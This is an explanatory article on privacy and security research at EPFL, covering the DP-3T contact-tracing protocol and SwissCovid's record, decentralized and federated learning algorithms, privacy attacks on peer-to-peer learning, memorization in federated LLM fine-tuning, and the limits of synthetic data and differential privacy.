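# Privacy, security and digital trust research at EPFL: the SPRING lab, the Center for Digital Trust and collaborative machine learning

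## The Lausanne groups and the contact-tracing protocol of 2020

The École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) is one of Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology. Carmela Troncoso founded its Security and Privacy Engineering (SPRING) research group to design systems that expose little personal data and to test how well other systems protect it. Martin Jaggi's Machine Learning and Optimization Laboratory (MLO) works on training a single model on data held by many parties. The Center for Digital Trust (C4DT) connects EPFL labs with companies, public bodies and civil society.

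Troncoso took her doctorate at KU Leuven in Belgium in 2011 and later joined EPFL. Since 1 March 2025 she has been a director of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Bochum, Germany, according to the Max Planck Society's profile *Professeur associé (EPF Lausanne) Carmela Troncoso, PhD*. Her department there is now also called SPRING, according to the society's *Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy (MPI-SP)*. But in September 2026 EPFL's directory entry, *Carmela Troncoso*, still listed her, the lab and five doctoral students, which fits a leave of absence better than a resignation.

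The groups share an interest in what each party in a system can infer about people from the data it handles. Because this depends on the party, researchers start by describing an adversary, the party they test the system against, and specify what it can see, what it can do and what it already knows. For example, a system may hide information from a neighbor with an antenna and still expose all of it to the company running its server. European data protection law requires purpose limitation, the principle that data collected for one stated purpose should not be usable for another. SPRING's designers try to build this principle into their systems, so that the data would be of little use to anyone who broke the rule.

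The same question arises in machine learning. Several hospitals can train a model together without sharing their patient records. Each hospital computes a change to the model from its own records and sends out only that change, called the model update. But the update depends on the records and may reveal some of them. The finished model can also leak information. In a membership inference attack, someone who has a person's record tries to tell whether it was in the training data. If the model was trained on patients of an HIV clinic, confirming that a person's record was used reveals their diagnosis.

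### How DP-3T works

In March 2020 health officials in many countries could no longer interview every COVID-19 patient and telephone every contact, and several teams proposed using smartphones for part of the work. One of these projects, Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing (DP-3T), started at EPFL and ETH Zurich and drew in researchers from across Europe. Troncoso, Payer and colleagues described the design in a white paper, *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (2020), which they first released on 3 April and last revised on 25 May. They aimed only to warn people who had spent time close to someone who later tested positive, without telling anyone who the patient was or where the two had met.

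Every phone starts from a random secret key. Each day it replaces the key by running the old one through a cryptographic hash function H, a calculation that is easy to do and infeasible to reverse:

SKₜ = H(SKₜ₋₁)

Anyone who holds Tuesday's key can therefore compute Wednesday's, but not Monday's. From the day's key the phone then derives a batch of short-lived identifiers, called EphIDs:

EphID₁ ‖ … ‖ EphIDₙ = PRG(PRF(SKₜ, "broadcast key"))

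The inner function, PRF, mixes the key with a fixed public phrase. The outer one, PRG, stretches the result into a long string of random-looking bytes, which the phone cuts into 16-byte identifiers. It broadcasts them over Bluetooth in random order, each for a set time. At 15 minutes each, the phone needs 96 identifiers a day. Two identifiers from the same phone look unrelated to anyone without the key.

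The phone also keeps a record of the identifiers it receives, and this record never leaves the phone. Each entry contains the identifier, how much the signal weakened on the way (a rough guide to distance) and the day. At 36 bytes an entry, the team's deliberately high estimate of 140,000 entries in 14 days comes to about 5 megabytes.

When a user tests positive, the health authority authorizes an upload. If the user agrees, the phone sends the server its key for the first contagious day, along with the date, and then switches to a new random key so that nobody can track the user from then on. All other phones periodically download the published keys, regenerate the identifiers and look for them in their own lists. A match counts only if the phone received the identifier on the right day and before the server published the key. The phone works out how long and how close the exposure was,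 and shows a warning if the result passes the health authority's threshold. The server's operator does not find out who received a warning. Because uploading would reveal a diagnosis to anyone watching the network, phones also send dummy uploads.

The chain of keys saves a great deal of data. Fourteen days of 15-minute identifiers make 14 × 96 = 1,344 identifiers, or 21,504 bytes. One 32-byte key and a date can stand in for all of them. (The team's own calculations assume five contagious days, so 480 identifiers and 7,680 bytes.)

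This compression weakens privacy, because anyone who downloads a patient's key can regenerate all the identifiers since the first contagious day and link them to one phone. A snoop who logged passers-by could learn that the infected person from 10:11 was also there at 14:14, which may narrow the candidates to very few people.

The "unlinkable" variant removes that clue. The phone draws a fresh random seed for every 15-minute period and hashes it to get the identifier. After a positive test, it uploads the seeds one by one, and the user can leave out periods such as Monday morning. The server hashes each identifier together with its time period and puts the results into a Cuckoo filter, without passing on the seeds. The filter is a compact table that lets a phone check for an identifier it has received but doesn't let it read out the contents. It can give false matches, and the team tuned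 it to give one per million users in five years. A dishonest server operator could still link a patient's identifiers from the upload.

The unlinkable design uses more bandwidth. Troncoso and colleagues estimate that each phone must download 2,880 bytes per patient, 80 times the 36 bytes of the basic design. Elsewhere they count a 32-byte key and a 2-byte day counter for the basic design, which makes 34. At Switzerland's spring peak of 1,390 new cases a day, each phone would have had to download 3.82 megabytes daily instead of 0.04. That is not much for a modern phone, so the linkable design seems to have been convenient rather than necessary.

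### The dispute with PEPP-PT

DP-3T began within a larger initiative, Pan-European Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing (PEPP-PT), which went public on 1 April 2020. PEPP-PT also endorsed centralized designs. Members of DP-3T complained on their project page that people were using the name PEPP-PT as if it meant a single system, and they resigned from PEPP-PT soon afterwards.

In PEPP-PT-NTK, the centralized design for Germany, the server creates the identifiers and keeps a permanent pseudonym for each user. A diagnosed person uploads the identifiers their phone has received, whereas a DP-3T user uploads the key to those their phone has sent. The server converts the received identifiers into pseudonyms, works out who was at risk and notifies those people. ROBERT, a related French-German proposal, differs mainly in that phones query the server for their users' risk status.

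DP-3T argued against a centralized design because the server could be misused. Its operator could reconstruct who had met whom and when, including people who never tested positive, and could recognize any user's identifiers in Bluetooth recordings. Keeping a promise to use the data only for health would depend on whoever controlled the server. Troncoso, Bogdanov and colleagues (2022), in *Deploying Decentralized, Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, cite Singapore, where police gained access to the databases behind the national app.

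One argument for matching contacts on a server is that it gives health authorities information about the epidemic that a DP-3T server never receives. The DP-3T team accepted that proximity data might be of great value to epidemiologists, and early versions of its design let users volunteer some. The May version removed this option. The team argued that an emergency was the wrong time to combine untested technology with research, and that proximity data could not show who had infected whom. In its retrospective, the team acknowledged that, as a result of this decision, the apps could not readily produce statistics to show that they worked.

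Users also learn less about each other in a centralized design. In a decentralized one, each phone does its own matching, so it has to receive some information about the patients, and a modified app can record the exact moment of each match. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux (2022), in *SwissCovid in the Perspective of Its Goals*, cite an ethical assessment by Lucie White and Philippe van Basshuysen, who concluded that centralized systems could carry less overall risk.

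Much of the dispute is about whether the server's operator or someone nearby poses the greater threat to privacy. The operator can learn about people across a whole country, including healthy ones, while someone nearby can learn about a few diagnosed people. That difference in scale favors DP-3T, at least where the state might abuse the data. It is less decisive where courts and regulators hold the operator in check, and where patients worry mainly about the people around them.

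### Vaudenay's objections

The sharpest early criticism came from Serge Vaudenay, a cryptographer at EPFL, who examined the first version of the white paper within days. In *Analysis of DP3T* (2020), he argued that decentralization created more privacy threats than it solved.

One group of attacks exposes diagnosed users. Someone who records an identifier and knows whose phone sent it can check whether a matching key later appears on the server. A paparazzo with a good antenna could do this to a celebrity from far away. Hobbyists could run "enriched" apps that add the place, time and a description to every contact, and pool the results. Linking phones to people might not be hard. A 20-minute scan in an apartment building found about 100 devices that advertised an identifiable name, some 10% of all the devices detected.

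The other group of attacks produces false alerts. An attacker collects identifiers where infected people are likely to be, such as a hospital, and rebroadcasts them near a victim. If one of the patients later uploads a key, the victim's phone reports a contact that never happened. Two accomplices can also relay the signals live. Vaudenay imagined people doing this to sideline a rival before a sports event or a job interview, and proposed that phones exchange challenges and answers so that a recording would be useless. Stopping a live relay would also require the phones to compare locations, the kind of data that DP-3T was built to avoid using. Vaudenay also warned that a violent partner or an employer could force someone to hand over the contact list on their phone.

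The DP-3T team replied that any warning system carries the risk of exposure. An attacker can register many accounts, use each for a few minutes and see which one receives an alert, no matter who does the matching. The team added that close friends would tell each other anyway and that strangers have no name to attach, so the people at risk are those who share a routine, such as a cashier or a fellow commuter. This is true but answers only part of the objection, because by the team's own account an attacker needs only one modified app in a decentralized system but many accounts in a centralized one. The unlinkable variant is the better reply. The team had added it on 7 April, the day before the date on Vaudenay's analysis of the older version.

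The two sides were closer on false alerts than their tone suggests. The basic design accepts a replayed identifier only on the day it was first broadcast, and the unlinkable design accepts one only within the same 15 minutes. Troncoso and colleagues conceded that live relaying is unavoidable when phones only broadcast. They also noted that in most centralized designs a diagnosed user could fake a contact without using radio, by adding the victim's identifiers to the upload. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux later reported a working attack on the Swiss app that tampered with the clock on the victim's phone so that it accepted old identifiers as current.

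### Apple, Google and the terms they set

Neither camp could have run a national app without Apple and Google, which restrict how apps use Bluetooth in the background. An app that must stay open on the screen drains the battery. On 10 April 2020 the two companies announced a joint decentralized system, Exposure Notification. It closely resembles DP-3T's basic design, except that the phone generates a new random key each day instead of deriving it from the previous day's key. Strangers can therefore link a patient's identifiers only within a single day. The DP-3T team recommended shorter windows of two or four hours.

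The announcement largely settled the dispute, since a decentralized app would now work better than a centralized one. By 2022, more than 40 apps in Europe and the Americas used the system, with an estimated total of at least 90 million downloads.

The companies' decisions then affected public health policy. At first their software calculated exposure itself and gave apps only summaries that could not be combined into a daily total. Switzerland, Spain, Portugal and Estonia wanted such totals, so their apps had to query the system repeatedly, and warnings came up to eight hours late until a later version fixed the problem. iPhone 6 owners waited six months for support. Troncoso and colleagues later wrote that the two companies had decided which apps were permitted and how they could operate.

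The Swiss parliament had required the source code of every component to be public, but Apple and Google's code was not. The government's ordinance exempted their system from publication by treating it as an interface of the phone. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux say that parliament "has been deceived", and blame DP-3T for strengthening the companies' monopoly. Any intent to deceive is hard to establish from the legal texts, but the ordinance clearly departs from the law. DP-3T itself urged both companies to allow an outside audit of their code.

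### What SwissCovid achieved

Switzerland launched its app, SwissCovid, on 25 June 2020. According to C4DT's showcase page *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, the company Ubique built it on DP-3T. A user who tested positive received a 12-digit code to enter in the app, which warned people who had spent at least 15 minutes within about 1.5 meters of that user.

Bluetooth measured that distance poorly. In the laboratory tests on which the settings were based, the signal counted as "close" 57.3% of the time at 1.5 meters and 45.6% at 3 meters. The developers replied that the app was meant to estimate exposure over time, and that patients' memories of who stood where are also inexact.

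Salathé and colleagues, including Troncoso and other members of DP-3T, published the first evaluation of SwissCovid in 2020. It covered 12,456 cases, in which patients entered 1,645 codes. Doctors had marked a reason for the test on 7,842 clinical forms, and on 41 of these the reason was SwissCovid. The study counted these 41 as infections that the app had helped to find. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux, who report the figures, argue that the 41 were very likely in quarantine already, because people in quarantine without symptoms could get a free test if the app had alerted them but otherwise had to pay. Nobody checked whether they were in quarantine, so "very likely" is stronger than the evidence supports. But the study also had no count of how many people the app had warned to produce those 41 results, so it shows that the process could work but gives little evidence of how often it did.

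Menges, Aschmann and colleagues (2021) estimated the app's contribution in the canton of Zurich in *A Data-Driven Simulation of the Exposure Notification Cascade for Digital Contact Tracing*. The number of app users advised to quarantine was at most 5% of the number of contacts whom manual tracers ordered into quarantine, and about one in 11 uploads led to a positive test in a contact. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux calculated from the same data that app-related cases made up 1.56% of Zurich's total in September 2020 and only 0.59% in the second half of October, when infections surged and tracers most needed help.

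The app was meant to speed up quarantine. In *Adherence and Association of Digital Proximity Tracing App Notifications With Earlier Time to Quarantine*, Ballouz, Menges and colleagues (2021) surveyed 393 infected people and 261 contacts in Zurich from August to September 2020. Among contacts outside the infected person's household, the 43 who received an app warning entered quarantine a median of two days after exposure, compared with three days for the 138 who did not (hazard ratio 1.53, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.03). The study found no clear difference within households.

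The app may not explain the one-day difference, since only 9 of the 73 warned contacts received its warning before a tracer called. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux suggest that app users were more careful people. The result held when the researchers compared app users only with each other, which weakens that explanation but does not show that the warning caused the difference. The sample is also biased against the app, because the researchers recruited contacts from the tracers' own lists and so missed strangers, such as train passengers, whom only the app could have found.

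Daniore, Nittas and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of the Swiss Digital Contact-Tracing App*, followed the app from January 2021 to March 2022:

| Dominant variant | Active users among residents aged 16 and over | Codes entered per positive test | Positive among app-warned people who tested | Positive among all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 24.4% | 9.9% | 7 of 37 (19%) | 6.1% |
| Delta | 22.3% | 3.9% | 2 of 7 (29%) | 12% |
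| Omicron | 21.5% | 4.6% | 11 of 27 (41%) | 41.7% |

The samples of warned people are tiny, so the fourth column is only weak evidence. During Alpha, warnings seem to have identified people at higher risk, but by Omicron, warned people tested positive no more often than everyone else. The figures for codes are much more reliable, and they point to a problem outside the cryptography. The share of issued codes that patients entered fell from 64% under Alpha to 26.8% under Omicron, while the number of users barely fell. Low adoption had already limited the app's reach, because both people in an encounter must run it. At 22% adoption and with random mixing, the app covers about one encounter in 20.

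Switzerland lifted almost all its pandemic measures in February 2022 and deactivated SwissCovid on 1 April. The app had reached about 1.9 million users, and 205,000 positive tests had triggered warnings through it.

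## Training models without pooling data, 2019 to 2026

A machine learning model contains a long list of numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them to reduce the model's errors. The gradient gives the direction in which the errors grow fastest, so each training step moves the parameters a little the other way:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

Collaborative learning splits the training of a model among several data holders, such as hospitals. In federated learning, for which the standard algorithm is FedAvg, a server sends the current model to every hospital. Each hospital takes one or more training steps on its own records and returns the result, and the server averages the results into the next model.

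Decentralized learning has no server. Each hospital takes a step on its own copy of the model, sends the result to its direct neighbors in a network, and averages what it receives with its own:

xᵢ ← Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xⱼ − η gⱼ)

Here xⱼ is hospital j's model, gⱼ its gradient and η the step size. The weight wᵢⱼ is zero unless i and j are neighbors or the same hospital. Information from a distant hospital takes several rounds to arrive, and the hospitals' copies of the model gradually become identical.

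### Making joint training work

A model may have millions of parameters, and in the plain decentralized algorithm each hospital sends all of them to every neighbor in every round. It could send rounded numbers, or only 1% of them, but the resulting errors do not fade and the copies never settle on the true average. Koloskova, Stich and Jaggi (2019), in *Decentralized Stochastic Optimization and Gossip Algorithms with Compressed Communication*, solved this with an algorithm called CHOCO-SGD. Each hospital keeps a public version x̂ of its model, which its neighbors also store. After a gradient step it compresses only the difference between its real model and the public one, and everyone adds the result to their stored version:

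x̂ ← x̂ + Q(x − x̂)

Q is the compression. The hospital then moves its real model partway toward its neighbors' public versions. As training converges, the difference and the compression error both shrink toward zero.

In tests on a ring of nine machines, CHOCO-SGD sent a random 1% of the numbers and did almost as well as exact communication, with 100 times less traffic. The machines trained a simple classifier, and almost all of them held examples of only one class, which makes agreement harder. Compression does slow down the averaging, but training hides most of this cost. The error after T steps on n machines shrinks roughly as

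1/(nT) + 1/(Tδ²ω)²

where δ measures how well connected the network is and ω is the quality of the compression (0.01 when sending 1%). Heavy compression enlarges only the second term, which fades faster, and the first is the same as with a central server. The proof covers problems with a single best solution, which leaves out neural networks. The team also set privacy aside, noting in a footnote that the training process might leak information about other participants' data.

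Hospitals can also save traffic by taking many local steps between exchanges. But if one treats mostly children and another mostly the elderly, each drifts toward the model that suits its own patients, and the average of those models is not the best one for everybody. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, a collaboration between EPFL and Google, correct each step for this drift:

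yᵢ ← yᵢ − η (gᵢ − cᵢ + c)

Here yᵢ is the hospital's working copy of the model, cᵢ is an estimate of the hospital's usual gradient, and c is the average of these estimates over all hospitals. The correction replaces the hospital's own bias with the direction of the whole group. It is needed even at the end of training. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) explains that the ideal correction makes each hospital's corrected gradient zero at the best shared model, so no hospital's copy drifts away from it.

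Karimireddy and colleagues divided a collection of handwritten characters among 100 participants, 20 of whom took part in each round. They counted the rounds a simple classifier needed to reach 50% accuracy:

| Passes over local data per round | FedAvg, sorted data | SCAFFOLD, sorted data | FedAvg, 10% shuffled | SCAFFOLD, 10% shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 258 | 77 | 74 | 62 |
| 5 | 428 | 152 | 34 | 20 |
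| 10 | 711 | 286 | 25 | 16 |
| 20 | over 1,000 | 266 | 18 | 11 |

With sorted data, where each participant has only a few kinds of character, extra local work made FedAvg slower than training with a single step per round, which took 317 rounds. Shuffling 10% of the data removed most of the problem. SCAFFOLD sends a correction with each update, which roughly doubles the traffic per round. If the comparison counted data sent instead of rounds, FedAvg would therefore beat SCAFFOLD in every row of the shuffled results. SCAFFOLD is most useful when participants' data differ sharply or when each round is slow to arrange.

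Another weakness of averaging is that one participant can move the result anywhere by sending an enormous number. Researchers call participants Byzantine if they may send anything, whether through malice or malfunction. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, showed that the seemingly obvious remedy of taking the median instead can fail even when everyone is honest. If honest updates are +1 or −1 with equal probability, their true average is zero, yet the median of an odd number of them is always +1 or −1. In an image test where half the examples showed one digit and a quarter showed another, models trained with median-like rules learned only those two of the ten digits.

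An attacker can also add a small error in the same direction every round, hidden in the noise of the gradients. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved that no rule that uses only the current round's updates can fully recover from this. In their method, each participant sends a running average of its gradients, called momentum. Averaging 100 independent gradients makes the noise ten times smaller but leaves a constant error the same size, so the error becomes visible. The server then limits how much any one update can change the result, a step called clipping. The guarantee assumes that the same participants are malicious throughout and that the honest ones have similar data.

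He, Karimireddy and Jaggi extended clipping to networks without a server in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (2022). Each participant pulls a neighbor's model toward its own if the distance between them exceeds a threshold. This threshold is hard to choose, and *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) describes the method as very sensitive to it.

### Tools for browsers and biobanks

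MLO built some of these ideas into DISCO, an open-source platform that runs joint training in a web browser. A user picks a training task and selects local files, and the browser computes updates on the user's machine. The browser then sends the updates to a server for averaging or exchanges them directly with other users' browsers. A small clinic can therefore take part without installing special software, but only with models that a browser can train.

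Jean-Pierre Hubaux's group at EPFL worked with researchers at MIT and Yale on SF-GWAS, a system that lets several institutions run a genome-wide association study together without showing each other the genomes they hold. Such studies search the genome for variants linked to a disease or trait. SF-GWAS combines homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted numbers, with secure multiparty computation, in which each party holds only fragments of a value that look meaningless on their own. The review *Technical and Legal Aspects of Federated Learning in Bioinformatics* (2025) reports that SF-GWAS analyzed 90 million variants in 401,000 people from the UK Biobank in less than five hours. It is fast partly because it avoids building a table of how closely every two people are related, which would cover about 80 billion pairs.

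SF-GWAS encrypts the intermediate results. In basic decentralized learning, neighbors see each other's unencrypted updates. Many proponents of decentralized learning had assumed that removing the central server protected privacy.

### The SPRING attacks

At SPRING, Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso tested whether removing the central server improves privacy in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (2022). They concluded that it gives no privacy advantage and usually makes privacy worse. They presented the results at a leading security conference in 2023.

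The team trained ResNet20, a small image classifier, on three public photo collections (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10), divided evenly and at random among the users. The networks included a grid of 36 users with four neighbors each, random networks with 3 to 24 neighbors per user, and a real social network of 32 people. The team averaged the main results over 16 runs, placing the attacker at random each time. Decentralized and federated models learn at different speeds, so the team compared them at the same generalization error, which is the gap between accuracy on training images and on new ones.

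When a user has few neighbors, their update reveals a lot about their data, because little else has been mixed in. In a chain of five users, the fifth user's update reaches the first with a weight of only 1/54, compared with 1/2 for the second user's. Membership inference worked better on a neighbor's update than on the averaged model that a federated user sees, even when the generalization error was close to zero and the federated model leaked almost nothing. The difference disappeared only once all the users' models were the same. Giving everyone more neighbors reduced this leak.

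But more neighbors also let an attacker subtract other people's contributions. Suppose the attacker has links to a victim and to the victim's only other neighbor. For one parameter, the attacker sees the three values that the victim is about to average: the victim's 0.9, the attacker's own 1.2 and the other neighbor's 1.5. The average is 1.2, so the victim's next step starts there. The victim then sends 1.14. With a step size of 0.1,

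gradient = (1.2 − 1.14) / 0.1 = 0.6

Repeating this for every parameter gives the attacker the victim's whole gradient. The attacker can then search for images that would have produced it, a technique called gradient inversion. Pasquini and colleagues reconstructed CIFAR-10 photos this way from batches of 16, and did so as well as a federated server could. The attacker must see the updates of all the victim's neighbors for two consecutive rounds. It doesn't need to know in advance who those neighbors are, because it can try different combinations of the updates it has received until the average nearly matches what the victim sends next.

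An attacker who breaks the protocol can also choose the victim's average. To make it 5 in the same example, the attacker sends 3 × 5 − (0.9 + 1.5) = 12.6 instead of 1.2, and the victim computes (0.9 + 1.5 + 12.6) / 3 = 5. The team reconstructed images from batches of 64 by choosing parameters that made the next gradient more revealing. The attacker has full control only if it sends last, but an attacker using values from the previous round still controlled at least 98.7% of the victim's model.

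In the "echo" attack, the attacker sends the victim's own contribution back, so that the model memorizes more of the victim's data. In a test on the 36-user grid, the victim's generalization error averaged about ten times that of other users. The leak persisted after all the models had converged.

Tests in the appendices showed that updates leaked more in networks of 64 and 128 users, because the average distance between users grew while each still had four neighbors. Leakage also increased when users took two or three local steps per round. Results were similar for a model trained on film reviews and for a smaller model with 225,000 parameters, though the smaller model tended to leak less.

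The team also tried the clipping defense from Jaggi's lab and found that it tended to strengthen the echo attack. Clipping limits how much other users' updates change a user's model, so the user's own data have more influence on it, which helps the attacker. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of several updates, would hide the individual values, but two colluding users whose neighbors differ only by the victim can subtract one sum from the other to recover the victim's update. If every user connected to every other user and used secure aggregation, privacy against passive attackers could match that of the federated setting, but each user would have to handle as much traffic as a server.

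The evidence is strongest on what an ordinary participant can learn, because a federated user sees only averages. The comparison with a dishonest server is less clear. A federated server without secure aggregation sees every update by design, while a decentralized user would have to connect to everyone to see as much. Pasquini and colleagues reply that current protocols do nothing to prevent this, and that any user could try it.

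Troncoso had argued for decentralization in contact tracing, but the two positions are compatible because a DP-3T phone receives random-looking identifiers, while a neighbor in decentralized learning receives numbers calculated from private data.

The experiments were limited to networks of at most 128 users, with mostly fixed connections and data drawn from the same distribution for every user. The membership test was only a simple threshold, set at its best possible value. The team expected better tests to raise the measured leakage in both settings without much changing the difference between them.

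### Replies and defenses

Ji, Heusdens and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning*, reached the opposite conclusion for cases where nobody can fully trust the server. They calculated how much an attacker's view reveals about one participant's gradient. Without secure aggregation, a dishonest server sees every gradient, while a dishonest participant sees only those of its neighbors. On SPRING's 36-user grid, a participant would see the gradients of 4 of the other 35 users, so the average leak would be about 11% of the server's. Image reconstructions among ten participants gave the same ranking. Ji and colleagues also criticized the SPRING paper for relying on one membership test, and showed that two such tests could disagree.

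Much of the disagreement is about which attackers to consider. Ji and colleagues compare a dishonest server with a randomly placed participant, while the SPRING team stresses participants who choose their connections. Ji and colleagues also find that, when secure aggregation hides individual updates, federated learning leaks least. Their criticism of the membership test is fair, but it doesn't affect the gradient recovery, which is simple arithmetic.

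Their calculation also assumes that a participant learns nothing about people beyond its neighbors. *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet, 2024) had already shown that this can be false. Suppose three people in a line repeatedly average their numbers with their neighbors'. The attacker, at one end, starts with 2. The middle person first sends 4, then 5 in the next round, which is the average of all three starting numbers. The person at the far end must therefore have started with 3 × 5 − 2 − 4 = 9. In a larger network, each message the attacker receives provides another equation, and enough equations can reveal many people's numbers.

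Reconstruction is harder during training because the gradients change at every step. The attack works best when they change slowly, close to the end of training and with a small step size. In a line of 31 participants, an attacker at one end reconstructed informative CIFAR-10 images from up to 28 places away. With a small neural network and handwritten digits, the reconstructions were accurate up to 26 places away. These conditions favored the attacker, because the attacker knew the layout of the network and each participant had a single image. The results disprove the idea that distance alone protects people, but provide little evidence about hospitals training on large batches.

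One defense is to change the shape of the network. Dekker, Erkin and Conti proved in *Topology-Based Reconstruction Prevention for Decentralised Learning* (2023) that exact reconstruction is impossible in certain networks where neighbors reveal only sums. Avoiding short loops helps, but the participants then need more rounds to agree. In *Low-Cost Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Learning* (2024), Anne-Marie Kermarrec's group at EPFL and its French collaborators instead had participants add coordinated noise to their messages, which cancels out as they average. This hides individual updates with less damage to the final model than independent noise.

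### What the finished model remembers

A trained model can reveal its training data even when the updates are protected. A language model can memorize passages and complete them when someone types the beginning, and every participant in federated learning receives the model. Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025) measured this risk in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*. The team included Jaggi and researchers at the Swiss company Tune Insight.

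They studied fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a special purpose. Full fine-tuning changes every parameter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original parameters and learns a correction to each large table of them, built by multiplying two thin tables:

ΔW = BA

The width of the thin tables is called the rank. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, a rank of 16 means training 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA cut the data exchanged by a factor of 130 in the team's experiments.

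Three participants each trained for five rounds on a different set of medical questions. The researchers had mixed in 1,304 real medical records from 296 patients and repeated 30% of the records ten times. They then gave the trained model between 10 and 500 tokens (words or parts of words) from a record and checked whether it produced the next 50.

LoRA reduced memorization by up to a factor of ten compared with full fine-tuning, but did not eliminate it. After five rounds, its accuracy on medical tests ranged from 1.8 percentage points lower to 0.6 points higher, depending on the model. The reduction in memorization was large for Llama 2 7B and smaller for Mistral v0.3 7B, though both models have 7 billion parameters. Federated training usually led to less memorization than pooling the data, but full fine-tuning still left rates that the team called alarmingly high.

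In tests with pooled data on a 3-billion-parameter model, the exact-match score for repeated records rose with the LoRA rank, from zero at rank 4 to 21% at rank 64 and 50% at rank 1,024. Accuracy barely changed, from 50.9% to 53.0%. An organization that uses LoRA at a high rank may therefore get little of the protection.

Bossy and colleagues used only pooled data in their tests of legal and financial texts and of a model with 70 billion parameters. LoRA lowered the large model's score for near-verbatim copying from 0.55 to 0.17 on legal texts, but only to 0.50 on financial texts.

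## What SPRING found about the limits of private machine learning, 2020 to 2026

SPRING used experiments and a theorem to test whether processing personal data can make it harmless but keep it useful, and found that useful results usually still revealed something about individuals. Examples of such processing are a hospital publishing artificial records, instead of its real ones, for outsiders to learn from, and a phone sending an online service a numerical summary of a photo instead of the photo.

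### Synthetic data

Synthetic data are artificial records drawn from a model fitted to real ones. Vendors promoted them as a replacement for older anonymization methods, arguing that no artificial record belongs to a real person. In *Synthetic Data*, Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020) tested this claim with a game between a data holder and an adversary.

The adversary picks a target whose full record it already has. The data holder draws 999 other records at random and flips a coin to decide whether the thousandth will be the target's or someone else's. The data holder then fits a generator to the 1,000 records, draws 1,000 artificial ones and hands them over. The adversary has to guess whether the target's record was among the originals. The team scored the result as

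privacy gain = 1 − (2 × share of correct guesses − 1)

Publishing the real data gives a gain of 0, because the adversary can look for the record. A gain of 1 means the adversary does no better than a coin flip. At a gain of 0.8, the adversary guesses right 60% of the time.

To prepare, the adversary takes 10,000 records from the same population, fits generators to samples with and without the target's record, and trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of output apart. The classifier can use summary statistics, how often each value occurs, or correlations between columns.

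The team used two public datasets, one of US census records (Adult) and one of hospital stays in Texas. It first tested three generators without formal privacy guarantees. IndHist draws each column independently, BayNet models which columns depend on which, and CTGAN is a neural network. For randomly chosen people, the privacy gain was close to 1. The team also chose five people with unusual values in each dataset, such as very high hospital charges, and many of them had much less protection. In the Texas data, an attack using summary statistics kept the average gain below 0.8 for four of these five people with all three generators. With CTGAN, one patient's gain was below 0.005, so the adversary was right more than 99% of the time.

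A data holder would struggle to predict who is at risk. IndHist ignores correlations between columns, yet on the Adult data an attack that used correlations lowered the worst privacy gain from 0.64 to below 0.32 and exposed a different person. The team chose these targets because they were likely to be vulnerable, so the results show how poorly synthetic data can protect some people, but they don't measure how many people are affected.

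### What differential privacy changed

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect the output of a computation. A randomized procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set of outputs O,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O]

A smaller ε gives a stronger privacy guarantee. At ε = 0.1, one person's record can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely. At ε = 10, it can make a result up to about 22,000 times as likely, so the formal guarantee provides almost no protection.

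Stadler and colleagues tested two generators with this protection: PrivBay, a version of BayNet, and PATEGAN, a neural network. At ε = 0.1, this protection mathematically guarantees a gain of at least 0.89, but two of the five unusual Texas patients had a gain below 0.1. The software was at fault, because both programs need the range and possible values of each column and, to save users trouble, read them from the real data. A patient with the highest bill in the dataset therefore changed the range in a way the adversary could see. When the team took the ranges from another year's records instead, the gain rose to the guaranteed level for most of the patients.

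This repair made the artificial data much less accurate. The average accommodation charge was $9,000 to $11,000 in samples of the real records, but $218,000 to $232,000 in BayNet's artificial ones. Using the real ranges reduced BayNet's average error from $215,000 to $9,000. It also lowered the gain to 0.35 or less for three of the five unusual patients, whatever the value of ε.

The team then trained models to predict which of five risk-of-death categories a patient belonged to. Models trained on 1,000 real records were right 72.2% of the time. Accuracy fell to 68.0% with BayNet's artificial records and to 62.0% with PrivBay's, even at ε = 10, a weak privacy setting. With 5,000 records, accuracy was 74.2% for real data, 68.9% for BayNet and 68.4% for PrivBay, so at this setting more data removed most of the extra loss of accuracy from differential privacy.

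For comparison, the team followed an older procedure described by NHS England, which groups categories, deletes rows with rare values and caps extreme numbers. Models trained on the resulting data made correct predictions 70.5% of the time. Two of the five unusual patients were well protected, but the other three had privacy gains of 0.3 or less under at least one attack. BayNet protected those three better, and PrivBay protected them even better than BayNet.

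Stadler and colleagues concluded that synthetic data offer no better trade-off than the older methods, but that depends on the use. A data holder who mainly wants to protect unusual patients and can accept distorted averages might reasonably choose PrivBay. It would be a poor choice for studying rare cases, a use that vendors advertised as a strength of synthetic data. In one test, including a single unusual patient's real record improved predictions for a similar patient by 19 percentage points. PrivBay at ε = 1 hid that record well, and the improvement shrank to 2 points.

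### The least-privilege theorem

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerry Saltzer and Mike Schroeder set out the rule of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the access that the job requires. Some machine learning researchers hoped to apply it to personal data. A phone would run part of a neural network on a photo and send the service only the resulting numbers, called a representation. Ideally, the service could tell from these numbers whether the person in the photo was smiling and learn nothing else.

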